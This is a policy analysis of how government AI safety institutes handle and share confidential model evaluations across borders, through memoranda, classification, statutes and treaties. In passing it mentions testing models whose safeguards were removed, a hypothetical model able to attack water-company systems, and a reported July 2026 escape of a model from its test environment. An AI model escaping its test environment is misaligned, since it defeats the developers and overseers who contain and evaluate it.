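The restrictions were still affecting Bulgaria in December. The revenue agency told taxpayers that it still had to send other countries the tax reports of multinational groups but would temporarily receive none in return, according to the Diacron Group's *Interim measures for non-reciprocal status for automatic exchange of CbC reports* (2020).

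This response was stronger than one regulator could make alone under a bilateral memorandum, because many partners stopped sending data at the same time and an outside body decided when the Bulgarian agency was secure enough to receive it again. But it did not recover the leaked data. The Global Forum requires a security assessment before any country can receive data, so Bulgaria should already have passed one.

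In August 2019, Bulgaria's data protection authority fined the revenue agency €2.6 million over a data breach, according to Enforcement Tracker's *National Revenue Agency*. Such a fine does not compensate the people whose data leaked, but they can claim damages under EU data protection law. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about this breach that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. But that law protects individuals, so a company could not use it to claim for a leaked manufacturing process.

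### What the firm can claim from a foreign authority

The firm could sue B in the firm's own country, but B would probably rely on sovereign immunity, the rule that the courts of one state generally do not hear claims against another. Both US and UK law make an exception for commercial dealings, but exchanging files between regulators is government work. Their exceptions for some injuries and damage to property are also unlikely to help a firm whose secret leaked from an office abroad.

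B has no such immunity in the courts of its own country, though local law may limit claims against public bodies. In the UK, the FCA is not liable in damages for how it carries out its functions unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights law. A firm in the technical-file example would have to show that one of these exceptions applied.

In England, a claim for breach of confidence may be more useful, because the firm can also bring it against a competitor that knowingly received the secret. The firm could ask a court to stop the competitor from using the process description and claim damages or the competitor's profits. The firm needs to act quickly and know who has the information.

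The firm could also make a direct agreement with B before A sends the file, as AI developers do with the government institutes that test their models. In the agreement, B could promise to:

- tell the firm promptly about any leak or legally enforceable demand;
- limit who may open the file and keep a record of access;
- waive its immunity and accept a particular court or arbitrator;
- pay a fixed sum if it breaks the agreement, so that the firm does not have to prove its loss.

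B may refuse the last two, and its officials may lack the power to agree to them. A contract also cannot override B's freedom-of-information law. But even a modest agreement would give the firm a right to be told of a leak, which it does not have under the memoranda between regulators.

### Are remedies worth much after a leak?

There is a good argument that preventing a leak matters more than remedying it. In 1988 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused to stop newspapers from reporting on *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir, because publication abroad had already destroyed its secrecy. A court could not protect the process description either once it was freely available online. Compensation is a poor substitute if the firm cannot prove what the secret was worth or which sales it lost.

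The argument is weaker for a leak that has not spread far. If the official sold the process to one competitor, a court order could still preserve most of its value. Remedies also affect how authorities handle information they receive later. Japan's tax authority took steps against leaks before the IRS resumed sending it information, and Bulgaria had to satisfy outside experts before its partners would resume. The threat of suspension can therefore protect other firms' secrets, though it doesn't help a firm whose secret has already leaked.

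A can reduce the risk beforehand by leaving out the process description or by showing it to B's staff only on A's premises. A can also insist that B record who opens the file, because prosecutors must identify an official before they can charge them.

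## What AI institutes hold and on what legal footing

Government AI institutes often test models without possessing them. A developer can keep a new model on its own servers and let an institute's staff send it questions, much as the FDA lets a visiting scientist read trade secrets on its premises. This reduces the risk of a leak, but the developer can cut off access at any time. The institutes' reports on these models are government records, so they raise the same legal problems as the technical file.

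### Access to a model and records about it

Developers give institutes early access to models so that testers can look for dangerous abilities before public release. By May 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests. Testers can use these versions to find out what a model could do for someone who got round its safeguards. A stolen copy of one would be unusually dangerous because a criminal could use it straight away.

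An institute that tests a model through the developer's servers has no copy of the model to send abroad, so a foreign counterpart that wants to test the same model needs its own access from the developer. If the developer installs the model on government computers, which may be necessary for some classified testing, the institute holds the model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Someone could then copy or leak them like any other file.

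| Material | Who produces it | Can the institute send it abroad? | Why keep it secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on the developer's servers | Developer | No, the developer has to grant access | Commercial value, risk of misuse |
| Model weights on government computers | Developer | Only if the law and the developer's terms allow | Commercial value, risk of misuse |
| Technical documents | Developer | Only if the law and the developer's terms allow | Trade secrets |
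| Test results | Institute, using the developer's model | Depends on what they reveal and on the developer's terms | They may reveal secrets or ways to misuse the model |
| Test methods and questions | Institute | Usually, without asking a developer | Developers could train models on the questions |
| Vulnerability reports | Institute | Depends on the developer's terms | Attackers could use them before a repair |

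Methods are the easiest to exchange. The UK institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, as open source, and several other national institutes use it (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Institutes can also cooperate on vulnerabilities when the developer wants them fixed. NIST (2025) reported that the US and UK institutes had worked together on evaluations that found security issues in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Both companies then made improvements.

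An AI institute's test results can reveal a good deal about a secret product, but they may not qualify for freedom-of-information exemptions that protect confidential information, because the institute produced them itself. The UK exemption for breach of confidence covers only information that an authority obtained from someone else, and Exemption 4 of the US Freedom of Information Act has a similar limit. An institute can argue that its results reveal information the developer supplied, or rely on another exemption, such as the UK's for harm to commercial interests.

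The results may be easier to protect once they are sent abroad. If the US institute sends its results to the UK institute, the latter has obtained them from someone else, so the exemption for breach of confidence becomes available. The exemption for confidential information from a foreign state should also apply.

### Four institutes

| Body | Place in government | Basis in statute | Power to compel access |
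|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Science department | None | No |
| US institute (CAISSI) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | None of its own | No |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | AI Act | Yes |
| Korea's AI Safety Institute | State-funded research institute | AI Basic Act | No |

The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It relies on developers' goodwill for access, and as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, only legislation could change that. The Freedom of Information Act covers the department and therefore the institute.

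No disclosure ban like the one on UK financial regulators covers the institute as a whole, so it can send a file abroad without a gateway, as long as it respects its duties of confidence and its agreements with developers. But if a journalist asks for the file, the department can't cite a general ban and has to rely on other exemptions.

The institute's staff are civil servants, so the Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to them. Section 3 makes it a crime for them to make a damaging disclosure of confidential information that came from another state. It does not give the same protection to files that came directly from a company. A foreign institute's report on a model may therefore have stronger criminal-law protection in the UK than the developer's own documents.

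The US AI Safety Institute was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News. An executive order had made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

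CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and its acting director is the head of NIST. Congress has not given it a statute of its own, although some bills would.

White House officials are also taking a larger part in running CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

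People outside NIST may now read test results that a foreign institute sends there, so NIST could find it hard to keep a promise that only its staff will see them. Protect Democracy maintains that both the science office and the cyber director's office are subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so journalists might still be able to obtain a file moved to either one. But a foreign institute should ask which office will hold its file and ensure that its conditions apply there too.

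The EU AI Office has much stronger powers because it enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models for the European Commission. The Commission may demand documents from a developer under Article 91. It may test a model under Article 92 to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and for this it may request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 78 sets the conditions for sending confidential information to foreign regulators.

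Korea's AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024 within a state-funded electronics research institute, has a basis in statute. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets the science minister operate such an institute to study risks, develop evaluation methods and cooperate internationally. But the Act does not give the institute access to models. When the government investigates a possible violation, the Act gives the minister the power to demand documents.

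### What the US agreements with developers protect

The US institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a memorandum of understanding, under which the institute would receive major new models before and after release. NIST also planned to give the companies feedback "in close collaboration with" the UK institute, so the companies knew from the start that some findings might be shared with the UK.

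In May 2026 the institute added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated the two earlier ones. Evaluators from across the US government may take part in the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST did not name any foreign partner in its announcement, and it did not disclose the confidentiality terms or the legal authority for the agreements.

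The legal authority matters because one US statute gives NIST unusually good protection to offer. Under the Stevenson-Wydler Act, federal laboratories can sign cooperative research and development agreements, known as CRADAs, with companies and other outside partners. The Act protects two kinds of information:

- A laboratory must not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from its partner under the agreement. This ban has no time limit.
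- A laboratory may protect results of the joint research for up to five years, including from freedom-of-information requests, if they would have been confidential had they come from the partner.

The ban should qualify under Exemption 3. The five-year rule is particularly useful for AI testing because it covers results the laboratory helped produce, which Exemption 4 protects least. But the laboratory "may" provide this protection and does not have to, so a developer would want a firm promise in the agreement.

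A CRADA gives NIST no gateway for sending a developer's secrets abroad. The ban on disclosure has no exception for foreign authorities, so NIST would presumably need the developer's consent. The developer could consent in the agreement, for example by naming the UK institute and the kinds of result it may receive.

The agreements with developers are probably not CRADAs. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). NIST does use the term CRADA when it signs one, as it did in March 2026 when it announced an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data without handing it over (*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). However, an agreement called a memorandum could still rely on the statute that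 authorises CRADAs.

If the agreements do not use that authority, developers rely mainly on Exemption 4 and on the Trade Secrets Act's penalties for officials who leak. These protect documents that developers submit reasonably well, especially if NIST has promised confidentiality, but protection is less certain for what government testers discover on their own.

The OpenMined project could reduce the sharing of secret material. It aims to let evaluators test a system even when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential. If the methods work well enough, an institute could run its tests without receiving the developer's secrets, though it would still have to protect the results. A foreign institute might be able to do the same.

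### The voluntary framework

President Trump set up a separate route for testing in June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning those with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmarking process. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, has only a consulting role in designing the framework.

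A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the two choose together. The order calls for "appropriate" protection of confidentiality and intellectual property, limits on use, and safeguards against insiders. It also says that its section on the framework does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

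Developers cannot enforce these protections, because under section 5(c) the order creates no enforceable right against the government or its officials. If an official leaked a model's technical details, the developer would need to base its claim on another law or an agreement with the government. An agreement with an explicit promise of confidentiality would be especially valuable after *Monsanto*.

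The framework may contain such promises, but the government withheld its full text in the Protect Democracy case. In August the White House would not disclose when companies would use the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

The order does not mention foreign institutes, so it is unclear whether one could be a "trusted partner". If one could, the US government would help decide whether that institute gets early access.

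### What the memoranda between governments say

The UK and the US signed a memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's published summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes "intend to" share information across all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". They also planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and would explore staff exchanges.

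The reference to contracts means that the US institute is not expected to pass on a developer's documents if it has agreed with the developer not to. A developer can therefore limit an exchange between the two governments without being a party to their memorandum. The summary contains no use restriction, no rule on onward disclosure and no duty to give notice of a legally enforceable demand, although the full memorandum may have such terms.

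Australia and the UK signed their own memorandum in May 2026, while Australia was still setting up its institute. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists shared information on AI risks, joint research and best practices for testing among the memorandum's aims. The overview does not mention confidentiality.

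The renewed partnership between the UK and Canada addresses secrecy a little more directly. The two governments will improve their information-sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Five Eyes are the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intelligence for decades. Their channels have established security rules and should suit a report on how a model could help someone attack a power grid, but they are less suited to an unclassified document about how a company trains its models. The announcement, published on 13 October, gives no confidentiality terms for such documents.

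Australia and the UK also plan to support the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The new name emphasizes measurement, which institutes can work on together without exchanging developers' secrets. The network has published nothing like IOSCO's admission test.

The most developed confidentiality rules in this area may well be in the institutes' agreements with developers, most of which are unpublished. Before two institutes exchange a report, each may need to know what the other has promised the developer, and those promises may themselves be confidential.

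### The dispute over access for the UK institute

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official said the aim was to secure US systems before the models went to partners, and also gave the reason "Because they're American companies".

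Anthropic appeared to comply. It did not give the UK institute its new model, Mythos 5.1, and said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". It added that it was working with the US government to reach more partners, including some abroad, as quickly as possible.

The UK had little legal basis to object. Developers gave its institute access to models voluntarily, and the published summary of its memorandum with the US contains no commitment to provide access to unreleased ones. A treaty protecting exchanged files would not have helped, because the institute wanted to run its own tests on the model. The US institute could have sent its results, but the UK would then have had to rely on another government's tests.

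The White House only made a request in September, but a developer that refused could reasonably have feared an order. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used export controls, the laws that restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, against two earlier Anthropic models. According to Protect Democracy, Anthropic suspended access worldwide within 90 minutes, and the government had never before used that authority to control access to an AI model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

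Powers like the EU's would have put the UK in a stronger position, but might not have secured access to this model. The AI Act mainly covers models that developers put on the EU market, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to organisations in the United States. If the US had banned the export, even a clear power to demand access would have left Anthropic facing conflicting demands from two governments.

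On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US had reversed its decision. American developers could again give the UK institute early access without conflicting with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But the reversal gave the UK no right to any model. Developers can still decline to share one, and the White House can make the same request before the next release.

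## Which form would fit AI institutes without statutory powers

An AI institute without statutory powers can already send a sensitive report abroad under a memorandum if the developer agrees. This arrangement is weakest when someone in the receiving country later demands the report. A short statute would address that problem faster than a treaty, but the receiving country has to pass it, and legislation has its own drawbacks.

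### The argument for a short statute

The case for a statute rests on four premises:

1. An institute can share only what its agreement with the developer allows.
2. A memorandum cannot override disclosure law.
3. An institute with no non-disclosure statute cannot tell a partner that publication would break its own law.
4. A treaty binds the state, but it takes years and usually needs implementing legislation.

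All four are open to challenge, but if they hold, institutes should rely on developers' consent for now and ask their legislatures for a short statute.

In practice, an institute without statutory powers can regularly share only what developers will accept, because it cannot demand access to a developer's next model and might not get it if it shared information against the developer's wishes. Its agreements with developers limit it less in law than they seem to. The US agreements appear to be memoranda, which may not be binding, and an institute may be free to share test results it produced itself. An English court would also not enforce a duty of confidence if the public interest justified disclosure, for example to warn a foreign government of an imminent danger.

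A memorandum cannot override disclosure law, but its terms can help meet the conditions of some exemptions, for example by providing evidence that a foreign state expected secrecy. A memorandum and existing exemptions may well be enough for most of the institutes' reports. Securities regulators make thousands of exchanges a year under a memorandum, and UK law also exempts information that must stay secret to safeguard national security. However, the AI institutes have no equivalent of IOSCO's review of applicants' secrecy laws. The UK's national security exemption is also subject to a public-interest test, and the public has an unusually strong interest in learning that a model it is about to use is dangerous.

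An institute's lack of a non-disclosure statute matters most when the partner's protection depends on the sender's law, as it does under section 24(d) of the Securities Exchange Act. The FTC's protection requires only that the foreign agency make confidentiality a condition of sharing the information, and a receiving country can remove the difficulty by copying that rule. An institute may also be able to cite another law. The US institute could cite the Trade Secrets Act, but only if a report contained a developer's trade secrets.

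Treaties are slow to negotiate and bring into force. The EU and Switzerland took nearly four years from the start of formal negotiations to bring their competition agreement into force, while developers release new AI models every few months. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an International AI Agency that could grow out of the institutes' network, and said that building such institutions might take "years or decades".

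Unlike a statute, a treaty could commit another government. No UK statute could have stopped the White House from asking US developers to withhold new models from the UK institute in September 2026. That is a reason for a treaty on access to models, since a treaty on the secrecy of reports would not have helped either. A government that wants either kind of treaty can begin with a statute, since it will probably need one to implement the treaty's secrecy clause.

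### Institute B asks for a report

Suppose institute A has tested an unreleased model and found that, without its safeguards, the model can break into a water company's control systems. The developer plans to release the model in six weeks. Institute B, in another country, asks for A's unpublished report, which has three parts:

- the finding, including how often the attacks succeeded;
- the method, including the prompts and tools the testers used;
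- the developer's confidential description of the model and its safeguards.

Criminals would gain most from the method, and competitors would gain most from the description. B mainly needs the finding so that it can warn its own water companies.

Whether A should send such a report is partly a question of policy. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a test for what the two institutes should give the international network. An institute would consider whether the information might be proprietary, and whether a leak could advance capabilities research or endanger national security. The answers sort information into three groups:

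- Institutes should share low-risk material by default, such as evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident.
- They should decide case by case on detailed test methods, forecasts of what models will be able to do, and test results for models that developers have released.
- They should not give the network the most sensitive material for now, though they might share it with a trusted ally. This group includes test results for unreleased models, access to those models, and reports of cyber incidents at developers.

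A's report falls into the most sensitive group today and would move to the middle group when the developer releases the model. Waiting six weeks would therefore make the report easier to share, but B would lose its chance to prepare. Thurnherr recognises that the categories are broad and need splitting. A's report is an example, because its finding is much less dangerous to share than its method.

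The network does not give B a right to any of it. Under its founding statement, cooperation "may include" sharing relevant information and exchanging evaluations, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). At their first meeting, members committed to share results only "as appropriate".

### Five ways to send it

The fastest option is a memorandum combined with the developer's consent. If the developer's agreement with A already allows findings to go to B, A can send the finding the same day. Otherwise A has to ask for consent, and a developer six weeks from release may not want a second government to see an unfavourable finding.

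Under this option, B relies on existing exemptions to protect the report from a journalist's request. If B is the UK institute, it can use the exemptions for breach of confidence and for confidential information from a foreign state. If B is the US institute, it can try Exemption 4, but that covers only trade secrets and commercial or financial information, so it might not cover a finding about attacks on water companies. If the report leaks, A can stop sending reports, and the developer can stop giving either institute its models.

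The developer could instead make its own agreement with B, then either pass on its copy of A's report, with A's permission, or let B test the model. B would make its promises, such as to report any leak, directly to the developer. But the developer would control what B sees, and might leave out the worst results. A could guard against this by sending B a digital fingerprint of the full report, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.

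If the report goes through the developer and B is the UK institute, B might also lose the exemption for information from a foreign state and the criminal-law protection that the Official Secrets Act gives such information. Each developer would have to negotiate with each institute, so this option would probably cover only a few countries.

A may be able to classify the method, since officials can explain how its release would damage national security. The US order on classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it suits A's own work better than a company's documents. If the two states have a general security agreement, as the UK and the US have had since 1961, B's state must protect what it receives. US officials can refuse a freedom-of-information request because the information is properly classified, but UK officials would still need an exemption.

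The drawback is that classification keeps the report from people who need it. Engineers at the developer and at B's water companies may lack clearance, and the warning would be of little use if they couldn't act on it.

A short statute in B's country could forbid B to release reports from foreign institutes. B could then refuse the journalist without weighing the public interest, and prosecutors could charge an official who leaked the report. A statute in A's country would authorise A to send the report and set conditions. Secure exchange in both directions therefore needs protection in both countries. Once the statutes exist, A can send a report as quickly as it could under a memorandum.

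A treaty could require A to send the report and B's state to protect it. But the developer would have released this model, and probably several successors, before the treaty came into force.

| | Whom it binds | Disclosure demands | Remedies | Speed | Number of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum with developer's consent | Poor: B has no new legal duty | Fair: B relies on existing exemptions | Poor: A can stop sending | Good: days, if the developer has already agreed | Good: any the developer accepts |
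| Agreement between developer and B | Fair: B and the developer, if it is a contract | Fair: B relies on existing exemptions | Fair: whatever B accepts | Fair: weeks or months | Poor: one negotiation for each |
| Classification | Good: both states and their cleared staff | Good: very hard to obtain | Good: prosecution | Fair: days with cleared staff, otherwise months | Fair: those with security agreements |
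| Short statutes | Good: institutes and their staff | Good: the statute can forbid release | Good, if the statute sets penalties | Poor until they pass, then good | Fair: each country needs its own |
| Treaty | Fair: states, and officials only through national law | Fair, or good with an implementing statute | Fair: claims between states | Poor: years | Fair: only those that join |

A's best course today is to split the report. It could send the finding under the memorandum with the developer's consent, send the method through classified channels if B needs it, and leave the description to the developer. The finding would benefit most from a statute, because B has to show it to too many people for classification to work, and existing exemptions may not protect it.

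### What the US bills would change

Several US bills from 2026 would put the US institute into law. They all deal with confidentiality, but they differ on foreign exchange.

| | Senate bill, S. 3952 | House discussion draft | House bill, H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Exempt from freedom-of-information requests | Whatever a company deems confidential | What developers and evaluators provide | What developers and evaluators provide |
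| Who may see it | The company and the centre | The public only with consent; no limit on other agencies | The public only with consent; no limit on other agencies |
| Foreign institutes | The centre coordinates with them, but cannot give them confidential content | The centre coordinates with them, but has no express power to send them information | The centre may share information with them, except in foreign adversaries |
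| Expiry | None for these rules | After three years | After five years |

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* is the most protective. The centre could give other agencies and the public only aggregated information that does not identify its source. That would rule out sending A's report with the developer's description in it, and a finding about one unreleased model is hard to anonymise. The developer could still send the material to B itself. A separate part of the bill would limit international coalitions on AI to countries with sufficient protection for intellectual property, which is a broader test than whether a particular institute can keep information confidential.

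The U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, took some of its text from the Senate bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It was a much larger package, at 269 pages, and included a three-year override of state laws on AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that this idea had already brought significant criticism to Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two lead sponsors. A dispute unrelated to confidentiality could delay a confidentiality rule in such a package for a long time.

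H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), is narrower. Jay Obernolte, the draft's other lead sponsor, introduced it on 18 June, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. Members did not settle the centre's budget, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it.

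The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would create a statutory gateway by letting the centre's director share information with a similar institute anywhere except in a "foreign adversary" (currently China, Russia, Iran or North Korea). This power should also satisfy the Trade Secrets Act, which punishes only disclosures that the law does not authorise.

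If A were the US institute and this bill were law, the director could send B the report without the developer's consent, which the bill requires only for making information public. The bill would not require B to promise secrecy or show that its own law protects the report. By comparison, the FDA may send trade secrets only to a government with a "demonstrated ability" to protect them. The director could impose similar conditions in a memorandum, and a developer could insist on them in its agreement with the centre.

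Developers have a particular reason to ask for a use restriction. The bill would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using a developer's information to regulate the activity it concerns, but the bar would not bind foreign governments. If B passed the report to a foreign regulator, that regulator might use it to fine the developer.

The bill's exemption also has a gap because it covers what a company provides. It would protect the developer's description of the model but might not protect the finding, which A produced. The director could publish some of the centre's evaluations, though it is unclear whether these include tests done under voluntary agreements. The centre could argue that a finding reveals what the developer supplied, but it would be safer for Congress to exempt test results expressly.

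Protection for incoming reports is uncertain too. The exemption applies to information from a "covered entity", which means an entity or group able to develop or evaluate the relevant AI systems. The UK institute can evaluate them, so it may qualify, although the drafters were probably thinking of companies. The discussion draft's definition lists non-profits, private entities and groups of organisations, so a foreign government institute acting alone would not fit.

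H.R. 9363 has no penalties for leaks, so prosecutors would have to use existing law. Its whole section on the centre would expire after five years, and the bill does not preserve protection for information the centre already holds. A developer that handed over a secret in the fourth year might have only a year of assured protection and then depend on Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act.

A few additions would make the bill a good model for other countries:

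- Protect reports from foreign institutes if the sender makes secrecy a condition.
- Protect the institute's own results where they reveal a developer's secrets or would help someone misuse a model.
- Require a foreign institute to show that it can keep a report secret and to accept limits on its use.
- Make it an offence for staff to leak protected information.
- Keep protecting existing files after the statute expires.

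None of this requires a power to compel developers. These bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

### Would legislation cost institutes their access?

Developers have reason to welcome a statute, because a legal ban on disclosure protects them better than an official's promise. They might also show the institute more if they trusted it. CSIS describes an October 2024 letter in which companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked Congress to authorise the US institute. They said legislation would bring "much needed certainty" to NIST's role. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that helped lead that effort, has also endorsed H.R. 9363, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*. This shows support for a permanent voluntary institute, though not necessarily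 for sending reports abroad.

There is also wider demand for trusted channels. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked better sharing of threat information and incident reports as the second most important measure for AI security. They had in mind exchanges between AI labs, industry and government rather than between institutes, but labs have the same worry about secrecy in both cases.

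The case against legislation is that it may go beyond confidentiality. H.R. 9363 would allow a study of whether the centre needs "additional authority". About a month after Obernolte introduced that bill, he and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would impose duties on developers. These include independent audits and incident reports (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

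A developer under such a law might give the government only what the law requires. Voluntary testing depends on informal cooperation, such as supplying a version of a model without safeguards or explaining an odd result. Thurnherr warns that adversarial relations would make it harder to work together on standards. Once lawyers have to approve every answer, an institute could understand less even if it receives more documents.

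A statute can protect confidential information without granting the power to compel its disclosure. H.R. 9363 would give the centre no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. The bill would also ban the use of developers' information to regulate them, which is meant to reassure companies that what they disclose will not be held against them.

A drawback of that ban is that a developer could report a serious flaw to the centre and then argue that regulators may not act on the report. Regulators could presumably still act on the same facts if they learned them elsewhere, but the text is unclear on this point. Congress could state explicitly that they may, and could add an exception for imminent danger.

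Supporters of compulsion can also point out that a developer might withdraw voluntary access just when a model is most worrying. Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and wanted action before the end of this Congress. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August he was seeking a September committee session on the bill and new language on containing AI systems. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill, introduced in July, as pending in committee.

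Legislators who want both a confidentiality statute and compulsory audits and fines would do better to pass them separately, as the House sponsors have in effect proposed. The confidentiality statute could then take effect even if the audits and fines failed to pass. Developers would still fear later regulation, as they would without a confidentiality statute.

### Secrecy and public scrutiny

There are good reasons to keep a report like A's secret for a while. The method could help criminals attack water companies before anyone had fixed the weakness. Even the finding alone could help them, since Thurnherr notes that leaked results can point malicious actors towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising. Developers would also be less willing to share unreleased models if competitors could read about them.

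Secrecy also protects institutes and developers from criticism they may deserve. If the developer released the model without fixing the problem, its customers would want to know that a government had warned it. The public might also want to know if A had found the danger and done nothing. Reports that governments pass to each other in secret are especially hard to scrutinise, because a journalist in one country may not know that an institute in another country has a copy.

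Some of the US bills would give companies much control over what the public learns. Under the Senate bill, information would be confidential if the company deemed it so, without anyone having to show that publication would cause harm. Under H.R. 9363, a developer could veto publication of anything it had given the centre, including evidence of a serious incident. Erin Houchin, another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objected to this kind of secrecy after a model escaped its developer's test environment in July 2026, saying the incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

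The details could stay confidential even if reporting were compulsory. The FRONTIER Act would exempt assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests once the government had them, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). Developers would have to publish some information about their models and risk management, but outsiders could not check it against the full assessments.

A statute could reduce the conflict by protecting each part of a report for a different period. The finding could become public when the developer releases the model or fixes the problem, unless officials can explain why it is still dangerous. The method might need protection for years, and the developer's description for as long as it has commercial value. The statute could also guarantee access for a legislative committee and allow earlier release in an emergency, as the FDA's statute does for some drug secrets.

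Institutes can make some of these changes without legislation. They could publish the standard terms of their memoranda and the number of reports they exchange with each country. In the example, A could ask the developer before testing begins for permission to publish a short summary on the day of release. A developer is more likely to agree before anyone knows the result.
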